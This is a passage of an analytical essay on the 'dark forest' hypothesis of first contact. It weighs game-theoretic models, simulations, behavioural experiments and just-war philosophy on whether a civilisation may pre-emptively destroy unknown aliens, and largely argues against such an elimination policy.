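Distance makes the problem worse, because a truly pre-emptive strike between distant stars is close to impossible. A weapon launched at nearly the speed of light towards a star 100 light years away takes about a century to arrive, so it can prevent only launches that are more than a century from now. If the stranger is about to fire, our strike will arrive too late to save us and can only be revenge. The householder, by contrast, has a reason to shoot because the shot can stop the burglar in time.

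When a side can't be sure of striking first, fear may even make it less likely to attack. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a bargaining game to study how each side responds to the other's aggression. If conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, a more aggressive opponent makes a side more inclined to fight. Otherwise, it makes that side more inclined to back down.

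The model also assumes that there are only two civilisations and that their weapons are equally good. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that the presence of many unseen civilisations could prevent the trap.

### Equals wait, but the strong may not

Two simulations in *Dark Forest Theory* relax some of these assumptions. In the first, a hundred civilisations are placed at random, and new ones copy the habits of survivors. A tenth are hostile, and strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time. In all twelve runs, the share that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less, so hiding spread as the theory predicts. But striking almost disappeared, with a share of at most 2 per cent. At these values, it would be risk-dominant if two civilisations had found each other and *M* were large.

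Civilisations in the simulation rarely find each other at the same time, so one that strikes whatever it finds mostly kills others that did not know it was there. It occasionally removes a real threat, but not often enough to make up for the strikes that fail or give away its position. Striking survived among peaceful civilisations only when hostile ones were common, strikes nearly always worked and nobody else could see them.

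In the second simulation, civilisations grow at different rates, learn from what they see and use versions of the formulas above to make decisions. Peaceful civilisations did strike in this simulation, but they chose their targets by size.

| Civilisation found | Share that peaceful civilisations struck |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
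| Larger | 0% |

Civilisations of equal strength left each other alone because a failed strike might bring a deadly reply, while weaker ones could do little in return. Most newcomers died before they had found anyone. Removing every hostile civilisation made almost no difference. Peaceful ones struck 37 per cent of those they found, compared with 36 per cent before. These results are much more like the novel than those of the first simulation.

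The simulation is less persuasive as advice to strong civilisations. It treats each strike as a loss to the attacker only 0.05 per cent as large as extinction. When this was raised to 5 per cent, peaceful civilisations struck only 1 per cent of those they found. In the running example, the loss from a strike is 30 per cent of the loss from extinction. The killing therefore depends on attackers giving almost no weight, *w*, to the lives they end, and the simulation gives no reason to set *w* that low.

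### Doubt about a rising neighbour

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, put more emphasis on the danger that well-meaning civilisations will attack. They simulate two civilisations whose technology improves over time. On its turn, a civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing, and an attack instantly destroys any weaker civilisation within reach. Being destroyed counts as a loss of 1. They vary the loss from attacking, which mainly represents moral reluctance to attack.

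The civilisations also differ in how deeply they reason. A level 1 civilisation assumes that the other acts at random. A level 2 civilisation assumes that the other is at level 1 and works out what it would do.

About half of all actions were attacks when attacking brought a gain, but very few were when it brought a loss. Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilisation whose weaker neighbour might soon overtake it.

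- If attacking was free, the strong civilisation always attacked.
- If attacking was a loss of 0.1, a level 1 civilisation attacked more often the surer it was that its neighbour would overtake it.
- With the same loss of 0.1, a level 2 civilisation never attacked, because it could see that its neighbour would have nothing to gain from attacking later.
- If a level 2 civilisation thought there was a 50 per cent chance that attacking was free for its neighbour, it sometimes attacked, in up to about 23 per cent of cases.

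The last figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points, so its exact size means little. Kuusela and Roy stress the contrast with never attacking. They conclude that civilisations that would rather not destroy anybody can still attack out of fear.

Reasoning about the other side's reasoning does not cause the trap by itself, however. When each civilisation knew the other's values, deeper reasoning stopped the attacks. The attacks returned only when each was unsure of the other's values, and a 50 per cent chance that a neighbour is selfish is high. If a selfish neighbour would certainly destroy us once it overtook us, it would be worth accepting a loss of 0.1 to avoid a loss of 1 at any risk above 10 per cent.

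These results are compatible with the threshold for striking. In this simulation, a strike on a weaker civilisation never fails, takes no time and provokes no reply. That corresponds to *q* = 1 and a *K* of one tenth of *M*, for which the threshold is only 0.10. The trap is most dangerous under these conditions, and distance and unreliable weapons would both reduce the danger. Kuusela and Roy also assume that civilisations cannot communicate, but they acknowledge that a simple message such as "I am not a threat" might be possible.

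### Fear in the laboratory

Nobody can observe how alien civilisations treat each other, but psychologists and economists have tested whether people attack out of fear alone. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) introduced a game to test this in *Preemptive strike*, and Simunovic also describes it in a thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*. Two people who know nothing about each other each see a red button on a screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both receive the highest possible payment. A player who presses it loses some money, but the other player loses more and can no longer press.

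Nobody can make money by attacking, so the only sensible reason to attack is to stop the other player from attacking first. A significant proportion of participants still attacked. The experimenters also divided people into groups on trivial grounds, but participants attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested 176 people with the same game and found that fear, but not spite, led to attacks between such groups.

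Simunovic regards holding back as clearly the better choice, but that depends on what the other player is likely to do. Holding back is certainly better if the other player holds back too. If an attacked player loses ten times as much as an attacker, however, pressing the button is better on average when more than about one in ten opponents would otherwise press it. Enough people may attack out of fear to make the fear reasonable, as happens in the war equilibrium.

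Researchers have also run experiments on what reduces such attacks. In Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), *Preventive Wars*, a rising power makes an offer to a declining one, which can accept it or fight. The rising power is more likely to win if war comes later, so the declining one has a reason to fight early. Participants fought fewer of these wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising power could commit to its future behaviour, and when the two sides could communicate or met repeatedly. Most of these conditions would be hard to meet for civilisations separated by centuries of travel time.

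Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player can "deactivate" the other, who loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can never strike back. They ran four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and considerably less hostility where the players trusted each other.

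The participants were humans playing for money, so these experiments are poor evidence of how an alien civilisation would behave, but better evidence of how humans would judge one. If people expect malice even where there is none, a human government is likely to overestimate *r*. With *q* = 0.9 and a true *r* of 0.1, waiting has an expected loss of 9 and striking has one of 39, but a government that mistakenly put *r* at 0.5 would strike.

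## Parties that neither side has seen

The argument for striking assumes that a strike makes our destruction less likely. If there are only two civilisations, whether that is true depends on how well the weapon works and how the target responds. But others may be watching, and a strike can show them where the attacker lives and what it is willing to do.

### Witnesses to a strike

In *MAD with Aliens?*, Janne Korhonen lists four things that must go right for an attacker to escape punishment. The attacker must identify everything it needs to destroy, hit it hard enough and permanently end the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third civilisation that is able and willing to attack the aggressor. The chance of a counter-attack is one minus the product of the probabilities that each condition holds. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, that chance is 18.5 per cent, and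 if it is 90 per cent sure, the chance is 34 per cent.

In the running example, if every counter-attack is fatal, an 18.5 per cent chance of one adds 18.5 to the expected loss from a strike. This raises the break-even value of *p* from 0.3 to 0.485. Even a risk minimiser should then spare any stranger that is less than 18.5 per cent likely to be hostile.

These probabilities are assumptions, not estimates, and multiplying them treats the four conditions as independent. A more destructive weapon could help meet the other three conditions, but not the fourth. If 20 unseen civilisations each have an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing our strike and destroying us for it, the total risk is about 18 per cent, however thoroughly we destroy the target.

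A witness would have some reason to respond, because an unprovoked strike is evidence that whoever made it is hostile. Suppose a witness initially thinks we are 10 per cent likely to be hostile. It believes that hostile civilisations always strike a neighbour they find, and that 2 per cent of peaceful ones also do so, out of fear, but would not attack the witness. After seeing our strike, it should think we are 85 per cent likely to be hostile. That is well above the 43 per cent threshold for striking first with a weapon that works 90 per cent of the time.

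However, if more than about 15 per cent of peaceful civilisations strike their neighbours, our strike is too weak as evidence to raise the witness's estimate of the chance that we are hostile above 43 per cent. A strike is therefore most likely to provoke witnesses where strikes are rare. A reprisal is still far from certain, because a witness that attacked us would risk exposing itself to others. Korhonen replies that attacking someone who has already shown a willingness to strike carries a different kind of risk from attacking a stranger without provocation.

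An attacker has a problem whether civilisations are common or rare. *MAD with Aliens?* treats the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, in which a million evenly spread civilisations would be about 200 light years apart. The attacker would see its target as it was 200 years ago, and even a weapon travelling at almost the speed of light would take another 200 years to arrive. In those 400 years the target could settle other worlds or build its own weapons. With only 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. If civilisations are much closer together, the target has less time to prepare, but more of them could witness the attack.

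Korhonen reasons that if technological species are rare, most other civilisations within reach are probably colonies or home worlds of the attacker or the victim, so any witnesses may well be related to one of them. The victim might have warned its relatives. The attacker's own colonies might fear a home world that exterminates its neighbours, especially as anyone seeking revenge may not distinguish the colonies from the home world.

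A target that looks easy to attack could also be bait. An advanced civilisation worried about hostile neighbours could build a decoy resembling a weak young society, wait for someone to attack it, and then destroy the attacker.

Yu makes a similar point using Liu's image of the forest. In *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), Yu warns that if a hunter shoots a child, "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter" (quoted by Dam). Yu therefore replaces Liu's rule of killing with a rule of concealment, and advises against even observing the civilisations one finds. The advice against observing seems too strong, since a telescope that only collects light doesn't reveal its user, but it makes sense for probes.

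*Colder Wars* takes the opposite view, that mutual deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Deterrence by witnesses has a weakness, because a witness can punish only a strike it can trace, and a civilisation might launch its weapon from an empty system far from home. But the attacker would have to be confident that nobody could trace the strike back to it, without knowing who was watching or what instruments they had.

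### How much an unseen party can change

Dam turns this worry into a theorem. Time runs in steps, and a civilisation wants to survive for as many of them as possible. It has located one stranger nearby and compares two courses of action, such as striking the stranger and leaving it alone. An unseen party *acts* if it attacks us, attacks the known stranger or helps us. We first work out which course is better if no unseen party acts. Dam proves that this course remains better, whatever else we believe, exactly as long as the probability that an unseen party acts is at most

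*m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

- *n* is the number of steps after the first one, and must be at least 2.
- *a* is the chance that we survive a step in which nobody attacks us.
- *m* is how many more steps we can expect to survive on the better course than on the other, if no unseen party acts.

The formula compares *m*, our gain from the better course, with the most that unseen parties could make us lose by taking it. In the model, nobody attacks us in the first step, so we have a chance *a* of reaching the second on either course. In the worst case, an unseen party destroys us in the second step because we took the better course, whereas on the other course unseen parties would have protected us almost perfectly for the remaining *n* − 1 steps. We then lose nearly *a*(*n* − 1) steps. If *w* is the chance that an unseen party acts, the better course is sure to stay ahead only if (1 − *w*) × *m*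 is at least *w* × *a*(*n* − 1), which rearranges to Dam's limit on *w*.

Dam's main example favours a strike about as strongly as any example could. We know that the stranger will attack us in every later step, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying us. Our own strikes work 90 per cent of the time, and *a* is also 0.9. With two later steps, we are certain to reach the first step and have a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second. If we leave the stranger alone, we have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the third, so we can expect 1.91 steps in total. If we strike, we have a 73 per cent chance of reaching the third, which gives 2.63 steps. The difference, *m*, is 0.72, and *a*(*n* − 1) is 0.9, so the limit is 0.445.

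| Later steps (*n*) | Gain from striking (*m*) | Most we could lose, *a*(*n* − 1) | Limit | Limit if unseen parties never help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The limit falls over long periods because *m* stops growing. Even with the stranger gone, we have only a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step, so striking never gains us more than about 7.3 steps. A capable enough helper could keep us alive for almost all 200 steps. The limit therefore falls to 0.039 because of the help we might lose by striking, not the danger we might attract. If unseen parties can attack but never help, the limit stays at about 0.47.

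The limit is higher when unseen parties are far away, because they need longer to respond. If no response could arrive before the fifth later step, the limit over six later steps would be 0.768 instead of 0.398. But in Dam's model, we can never be certain that no unseen party is nearby.

The limit is much lower for the strangers that an elimination policy is meant to cover. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the stranger is this aggressor, and that otherwise it does nothing, even if we attack it. Over two later steps, *m* is then 0.072 and the limit is about 7 per cent. If the stranger has a one-in-a-billion chance of being the aggressor, striking is sure to remain better only if the chance that any unseen party acts is also below one in a billion. Dam counts only survival time, so this is a problem for the argument even if we accept that no other downside of a strike matters.

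### An unseen party can also favour a strike

Dam writes that the results "recommend no course", so the theorem is not an argument for peace. If the chance that an unseen party acts is above the limit, some beliefs about how it would act favour the other course, but not all do. For example, if we are sure that unseen parties will act but think they will do the same whatever we choose, we have no reason to spare the known aggressor.

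If leaving the stranger alone is the better course when nobody else acts, the limit for restraint is again below one half. Collaboration can be more secure, but only if we assume that unseen parties never help us. If we know that the stranger will return our cooperation and otherwise do nothing, which makes it hardly an unknown threat, we can compare collaborating with leaving it alone. Over sixty later steps, the limit for collaborating is 0.85 if unseen parties never help us and 0.459 if they might.

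Dam also describes a case in which attacking a harmless stranger protects us from somebody else. A strong enemy that we have not seen knows where we are. It can attack only once, and that attack would destroy us 99 per cent of the time if we were still there when it arrived. A weak enemy will find us only if we strike the stranger, and its attack would destroy us 10 per cent of the time.

If we do nothing, attacking us is worth 0.891 to the strong enemy, on a scale where destroying us for certain is worth 1. Attacking somebody else is worth 0.847, so it attacks us. If we strike the stranger, the weak enemy notices and attacks us first. The strong enemy is then less likely to find us still there, so the value of attacking us falls to 0.803 and it attacks somebody else. We can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps if we strike, compared with 1.97 if we do nothing. Dam calls this *displacement*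 because the strong enemy leaves us for a better target, not out of fear.

The example works only if the strong enemy knows that the weak one will get there first and the value of its alternative is between 0.803 and 0.891. It proves that an unseen party can make a strike safer, but gives us no reason to expect one that does. Manson's objection to acting on mere possibilities applies here too, since we can imagine an unseen party that would make either striking or holding back fatal. To choose between them, we need evidence about how unseen parties are likely to respond. A witness who sees us destroy a peaceful people has reason to fear us, whereas one who sees us destroy a known aggressor may be grateful. This suggests that witnesses are a greater danger to a civilisation with an elimination policy than to one that strikes only proven enemies.

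### What one neighbour would suggest

Jebari co-wrote the earlier paper warning that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap. Jebari and Asker now argue that if we found a civilisation near us, there would probably be many more that we had not found. If a civilisation typically had one neighbour within 100 light years, for example, a galaxy of the size assumed in *MAD with Aliens?* would hold nearly two million civilisations.

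Some of these civilisations would presumably be much older and stronger than ours, yet none has destroyed us. Jebari and Asker infer that there may be "a mechanism that prevents ETI [extraterrestrial intelligence] from attacking us". If we and our neighbour both reason this way, each will think the other unlikely to attack, and neither will need to attack out of fear.

How reassuring this is depends on what has prevented attacks, which Jebari and Asker leave open. If civilisations hold back because they fear that witnesses would punish a strike, we should hold back too. If weapons do not work over such distances, we have little to fear from the neighbour and cannot strike it either. But if nobody has attacked us because nobody has noticed us, we have no protection once somebody does. A single neighbour would also be weaker evidence that civilisations are common if its presence were a coincidence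 or if life had spread from one planet to the other.

### Earth has been visible for a long time

We have not found another civilisation, but life on Earth has survived while being detectable from elsewhere in the galaxy. The astronomer David Kipping tells Big Think that an advanced civilisation could infer life on Earth from its oxygen-rich atmosphere. Oxygen has been a lasting part of the atmosphere for more than two billion years, and light needs only about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the evidence has had time to reach all of it. Signs of our industry have travelled only about 200 light years.

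Kipping criticises arguments for staying silent that treat hiding as perfectly safe, since a hostile civilisation may be able to find us without our signals. Silence may still be useful if others can see that Earth has life but not that it has radio.

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith applies the same point to the killing. Space is mostly transparent, and human scientists are already considering using the Sun's gravity as a lens to see mountains and oceans on planets around other stars. The most advanced civilisations could presumably see much more. Smith argues that if destroying everyone were rational, they would look at every star and wipe out whatever they found, and that our survival suggests they do not. A defender of the dark forest might say that the strongest civilisations are hiding too, and so build nothing that others could see. Smith then asks, "who is there to do the galactic extermination?"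 This reply is less persuasive, since a small hidden civilisation with one very good weapon might be enough.

Machines could also kill without a civilisation nearby. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), in *Hunters in the dark*, used game theory to analyse the deadly probes that Brin had described. *MAD with Aliens?* points out that a hostile civilisation a billion years old would have had time to station automated sentinels around most stars. Waiting until the victims had developed technology would be foolish, so a strict risk minimiser would have had the sentinels sterilise Earth while it held only microbes.

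Our survival is therefore evidence against a thorough elimination policy, at least by anyone who has been able to reach us for a long time. It is much weaker evidence against a policy of striking only technological civilisations. A weapon cannot travel faster than light, so nobody more than about 100 light years away could have seen our industry and hit us by now. For radio, which we have used for little more than a century, the distance is about 50 light years. Even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, an average of only about 0.5 would be within 100 light years of us.

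Inferring anything from our own survival is also difficult, because we could not have observed the alternative. Imagine two galaxies that each have 100 planets with life. In one, killers destroy the life on 99 of them, and in the other nobody destroys any. Before considering our survival, we think we are equally likely to be in either. Both galaxies have at least one surviving planet where someone could ask this question. If we consider only that, our survival is not evidence for either galaxy, and the chance that we live in the peaceful one stays at 50 per cent. But if we reason as though we could have been on any of the 200 planets, our survival was 100 times more likely in the peaceful galaxy, and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right.

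Evidence from other planets mostly avoids this difficulty, because we would be here to look at them whether or not somebody had sterilised them. If telescopes found ten nearby worlds whose air had been rich in oxygen for a billion years, it would be hard to believe that anyone in the region was destroying life wherever it appeared. Finding none would be less informative, since life may simply be rare. Finding a neighbour to strike, as in Jebari and Asker's argument, would likewise give us better evidence than we have now that civilisations do not destroy everyone they find, unless that neighbour was itself destroying the others.

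## Killing on suspicion: rights and necessity

Suppose a strike was sure to work, nobody would ever see it and it would make us safer. Many people would still think it wrong to destroy a civilisation that has done nothing to us, because its people have a right not to be killed for what they might do. The running example includes the value we place on their lives in the loss of 30, so a great enough danger can outweigh it. But a right limits what we may do to people even when violating it would have better results. Most of us think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need, even though this would save more lives.

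Most people who believe in this right also accept killing in self-defence, so a defender of the dark forest argument can reply that a strike is self-defence.

### Four conditions on defensive killing

Philosophers and lawyers usually place four conditions on killing in self-defence.

- *Liability*: the people we kill have done something that weakens or removes their right against attack.
- *Imminence*: the attack is under way or about to begin.
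- *Necessity*: nothing less harmful would protect us well enough.
- *Proportionality*: the harm we do is not excessive compared with the harm we prevent.

There are two main accounts of liability. In the just war tradition, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), everyone starts out immune from attack, and "innocent" means currently harmless. Soldiers lose this immunity by posing a threat, whichever side they fight on. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), McMahan argues instead that people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. The Open University's course page *McMahan’s criticism of Walzer* illustrates the difference with the Jews of Warsaw who fought German soldiers coming to send them to extermination camps in 1943. The fighters threatened the soldiers but were doing nothing wrong, so on McMahan's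 view they kept their right to life.

On both accounts, we have no reason to think an unknown stranger is liable. As far as we know, it is not attacking anyone, and we cannot hold it responsible for a threat that may not exist.

A strike is also hard to justify as proportionate. McMahan points out that we have to discount a threatened harm by its probability. If each civilisation has 10 billion people and *p* is 0.1, a strike that is certain to succeed kills 10 billion people to prevent an average of 1 billion deaths. If *p* is one in a billion, it prevents an average of 10 deaths. We may kill more people than we save when we kill several murderers to protect one victim, but only because the murderers are liable.

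A strike may be unnecessary even if, as a risk minimiser will say, it leaves less risk than hiding or building shelters. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1977) prefers measures short of war whenever they promise "similar or nearly similar effectiveness", so a slightly less effective protection can still rule out an attack.

### Why imminence matters

The classic statement of the imminence condition comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, American sympathisers were using it to supply Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States at night, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later told the British that they had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and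 leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Webster's test can permit a pre-emptive attack but not a preventive one. The United Nations Charter may be stricter, because it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this permits pre-emption. McMahan reports no such disagreement about preventive war, which is plainly illegal.

We can never meet Webster's test between distant stars, because a strike launched when an attack is imminent would arrive too late to prevent it. A defender of striking can fairly object that a rule no longer serves its purpose if it forbids us to act until acting is useless. To answer this objection, we need to know what the condition is for.

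Imminence may matter only as evidence that harm is likely. McMahan notes that all defence is preventive in a sense, because we cannot defend ourselves against harm we have already suffered. When an attack is in progress, further harm is very likely, but the attacker may still be incompetent, change their mind or fall ill, and an attack that is not imminent can be more certain to cause harm.

In an example from McMahan, you have an illness that will paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless, and you find his diary, which sets out the plan in detail. The police decide that you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy now if you really have no other way to save yourself. The law normally forbids this because people in danger are supposed to go to the police and because an enemy who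 has time may change his mind, but neither reason has much force here.

Walzer also rejects imminence as the dividing line and replaces it with *sufficient threat*, which has three parts: an evident intention to injure, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. His main example is the Six Day War of 1967. That May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel depended on reservists whom it could not keep in uniform for long, and it attacked on 5 June. Walzer calls this attack legitimate even though Egypt probably did not intend to start the war.

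This standard is more reasonable than Webster's for civilisations that are far apart, but it does not support the elimination policy. Liu's technological explosion might show that waiting is dangerous, but that would meet only the third part of the test. We would still need signs that this particular stranger meant to harm us and was preparing to do so. Walzer denies that a growth in power counts as preparation for war, and he describes soldiers who are only a possible, distant danger as "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

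### A rule that everyone could use

In *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban (2004) opposes a general permission for preventive war, under which a state may attack a potential enemy whenever fighting now is better than fighting later. He judges a rule by its effects when most states follow it most of the time, and he objects to the effects this one would have.

Luban argues that this would lead to far too many wars. Even Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 that a universal principle of prevention would give India and Pakistan the right to attack each other, and Luban adds many other pairs of rivals. The rule would also make war depend on guesses about distant threats, about which reasonable people disagree and frightened leaders reason badly. Once the war has started, nobody can find out whether the guess was right. Governments could also exaggerate threats in bad faith, but Luban gives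 this less weight because the other problems arise even when everyone is honest.

Permitting rivals to attack each other on suspicion would also create some of the danger it was meant to remove, because it would add to the mutual fear that drives a Hobbesian trap. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, contrasts this with a world where states rarely attack first, so waiting is safer for both sides. Shue allows an exception for enemies who will try to kill us whatever we do, since our restraint cannot calm them. But if we attack anyone else, or leave it unclear whom we will attack, we give many others a reason to strike us.

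Luban also makes an exception for rogue states, which have a militaristic government, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do harm. His model is Germany in the mid-1930s. Only a rogue state's potential victims may attack it. We could not class an unknown stranger as a rogue state, because we know nothing of its ideology or record. However, a civilisation that had already carried out a few strikes under an elimination policy would fit the description closely.

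It might seem that any stranger becomes a near-certain danger if we wait long enough. Luban considers a rival with a 10 per cent chance of attacking each year. If *T* is the total probability that we treat as equivalent to an imminent attack, and *y* is the chance of an attack each year, we reach that total after

log(1 − *T*)/log(1 − *y*)

years. For *T* = 80 per cent, this is just over 15 years. The neighbour with a one in 100,000 yearly chance would take about 161,000 years. Luban refuses to call such attacks imminent. A low yearly chance suggests that the rival does not now intend to attack, and the total is high only because intentions may change or accidents may happen. A case for war should instead rest on facts about the rival's history, policy and likely aims.

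This argument is weaker between civilisations that have never communicated. They have no shared practice of restraint to protect, and a strike that nobody saw could not weaken such a practice anyway. But we can still ask whether we would accept our own principle if others applied it to us. McMahan describes how critics applied this test to the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, which relied on Iraq's supposed weapons, its past aggression and its threatening language. The critics replied that all three were true of the United States. Likewise, if we may destroy a stranger because we cannot verify that it is harmless, it may destroy us for the same reason.

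### Hard cases

McMahan's main objection to preventive war is that it kills people who are not responsible for any threat. To test this objection, McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes. More than 99 per cent of people with this combination become serial killers, even after the best treatment, and the boy already torments animals. He has committed no crime, but many people would reluctantly agree to keep him away from others for life.

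McMahan thinks this may be permissible but would still wrong the boy. We would be overriding his rights in order to protect others, and would owe him compensation, such as a great effort to make his life happy. Killing him would be disproportionate if confinement worked, though perhaps not if killing were the only way to stop him.

A civilisation that was certain to become lethal would be in a similar position. The example relies on near certainty, so it offers little support for a strike at *p* = 0.1, let alone at one in a billion. Confining one child could also save several people from a future killer, whereas a strike may kill as many people as it saves. We also could never compensate a people we had exterminated.

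Having a last chance to act may make a strike necessary without making its victims liable to be killed. You may kill the enemy with the diary partly because you will soon be helpless, but also because he has planned your murder. If you were about to be paralysed and simply did not know your neighbour's intentions, you would not be permitted to kill the neighbour to be safe.

McMahan goes further than most in saying that an intention alone can make someone liable. In a second version of the example, the enemy has made no plans, but has decided to kill you and told you so. McMahan thinks you may still kill him, because his decision has put your life at risk. In practice, this permits very little, since we cannot read minds and a government contains many people with conflicting aims. A stranger that had already destroyed other civilisations would be a better candidate for liability, since McMahan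 accepts that a past wrong can make someone liable if it also makes a future attack more likely.

An *innocent threat* is someone who endangers you through no fault of their own. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, someone throws a man down a well towards you, and you will die unless you destroy him as he falls. The Open University's *More on Walzer’s theory of self-defence* explains that Walzer would let you defend yourself, because the danger justifies self-defence even when the person who poses it is not to blame. South African law also allows self-defence against blameless attackers. McMahan's account has more difficulty with this case, since the falling man is not responsible for anything.

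If we may kill the falling man, perhaps we could also destroy a peaceful civilisation whose runaway machines were about to kill us. But the man is already falling, while an unknown civilisation may never endanger anyone. We should also aim at the machines if we can. Most people on the planet would be bystanders, and the right to kill someone who is falling on you doesn't extend to bystanders.

The same problem arises, less severely, in attacks on armies. McMahan points out that when a government is only planning a war, most of its soldiers know nothing about the plan. Conscripts bear little responsibility for it, and some soldiers will have left the army before the fighting starts. The planned bombing of Soviet cities would have killed mostly civilians. If a stranger's attack is a thousand years away, and its people live about as long as we do, nobody killed by a strike today would have taken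 part in it.

Attacking only a country's weapons is easier to defend than destroying the country. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would produce material for a bomb. The reactor was due to start operating soon, and bombing it after that would have released radioactive material. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the raid was legitimate, partly because Israel chose a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. He says there were no casualties, although histories of the raid usually record eleven deaths.

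### When rights give way

Few philosophers think that we must respect rights whatever happens. *Threshold deontology* is the view that it is wrong to violate someone's rights even for a better result, unless the alternative is bad enough. In *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, McMahan describes a constraint of this kind, under which we may kill an innocent person only if necessary to prevent something "vastly worse".

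Walzer's threshold is the *supreme emergency*, in which a community faces an imminent and extraordinarily terrible danger. His example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942, when Nazi Germany seemed close to victory and bombers were the only weapon that could reach Germany. The bombers were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Walzer argues that Britain was then permitted to bomb civilians deliberately if it had no other way to avoid defeat, but that doing so was still a crime against innocent people. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had made other ways of winning possible. Walzer condemns the attacks after that point, which killed most of the roughly 300,000 Germans who died in the bombing.

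According to Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, the philosopher Brian Orend thinks that every available option in a supreme emergency is a severe moral violation.

If we count lives impartially, a strike on a whole civilisation hardly ever crosses the threshold, even when our own extinction is at stake. Suppose we may kill innocent people only to save at least 100 times as many. If both civilisations have 10 billion people, a strike saves at most one person for each person it kills, or five if the stranger also threatens four other civilisations of that size. A strike on a colony of 10 million strangers would save 1,000 × *p* of our people for each stranger killed, which reaches the threshold at *p* = 0.1. Strangers who are liable to be killed would not count in the same way as innocent people, but the children would.

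The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and critics of threshold deontology argue that any figure would be. But no threshold above one would permit us to strike a people as numerous and innocent as we are if they threatened only us.

Walzer's version is less impartial and more favourable to someone facing extinction, because it gives special importance to the survival of one's own community. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron asks whether our enemies could use the same exemption. If they can, two frightened civilisations might each claim a right to exterminate the other. Walzer's conditions would usually prevent this, since recognising a terrible danger does not permit attacks on the innocent while other means are available. Walzer also thinks the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory seemed without it. If we knew that a fatal attack was coming and had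 no other defence, a rights theorist might permit a strike or, like Orend, say that we would do wrong either way, but the mere possibility of an attack is not such an emergency.

### The duty to one's own people

There is also a serious case for killing on suspicion. A person may choose to die rather than kill someone innocent, but a government that makes this choice imposes it on everyone it is supposed to protect, including children who have done nothing wrong either. If the government wrongly trusts the stranger and its citizens are all killed, it cannot apologise to them or learn from the error.

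Too much restraint can also lead to deaths on both sides. Luban takes seriously the argument that Britain and France could have avoided a world war by attacking Germany before it rearmed. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, use a model of decisions about rogue states to argue that it may sometimes be right to extend self-defence beyond imminent threats. *The "Bush doctrine"* objects that the United Nations Charter tries to eliminate international violence, even though force may sometimes prevent greater harm.

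In *Leviathan*, Hobbes makes the more radical argument that where people have no common power over them, nothing is unjust, and each may do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive. Our usual limits on self-defence assume that there are police to call, courts to punish attackers and some assurance that others will obey the same rules. States have no ruler above them, but they can still uphold some rules of war by retaliating against violators, provided the victim survives the first violation. A civilisation that holds back among strangers who can destroy it in one blow may be making itself their prey, which Hobbes thought nobody had a duty to do.

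Walzer accepts that states may have to fight sooner than individuals would, because states cannot call the police. He compares a threatened state to a man in the Wild West whose enemy has announced that he will kill him, and who may therefore attack the enemy by surprise first. But the absence of a sheriff does not permit the man to shoot every traveller who might turn out to be an enemy. It weakens the case for waiting until an attack is imminent, and it does not affect whether the person he shoots is liable to be killed.

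The duty to protect one's own people has limits too. Parents should do far more for their own child than for a stranger's, but they may not kill the stranger's child to get a heart for their own. If none of us may kill an innocent person to save our own life, it is hard to see how we could give our government the right to do it for us.

A Hobbesian will reply that, without a common power, each of us does have that right. But Hobbes also thought that reason requires us to seek peace as far as we have any hope of it, so his view does not support striking every stranger for a tiny gain in safety. His view also applies to both sides, so if nothing is unjust between strangers, the aliens in *The Killing Star* did humanity no wrong.

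## Moral uncertainty about what is destroyed

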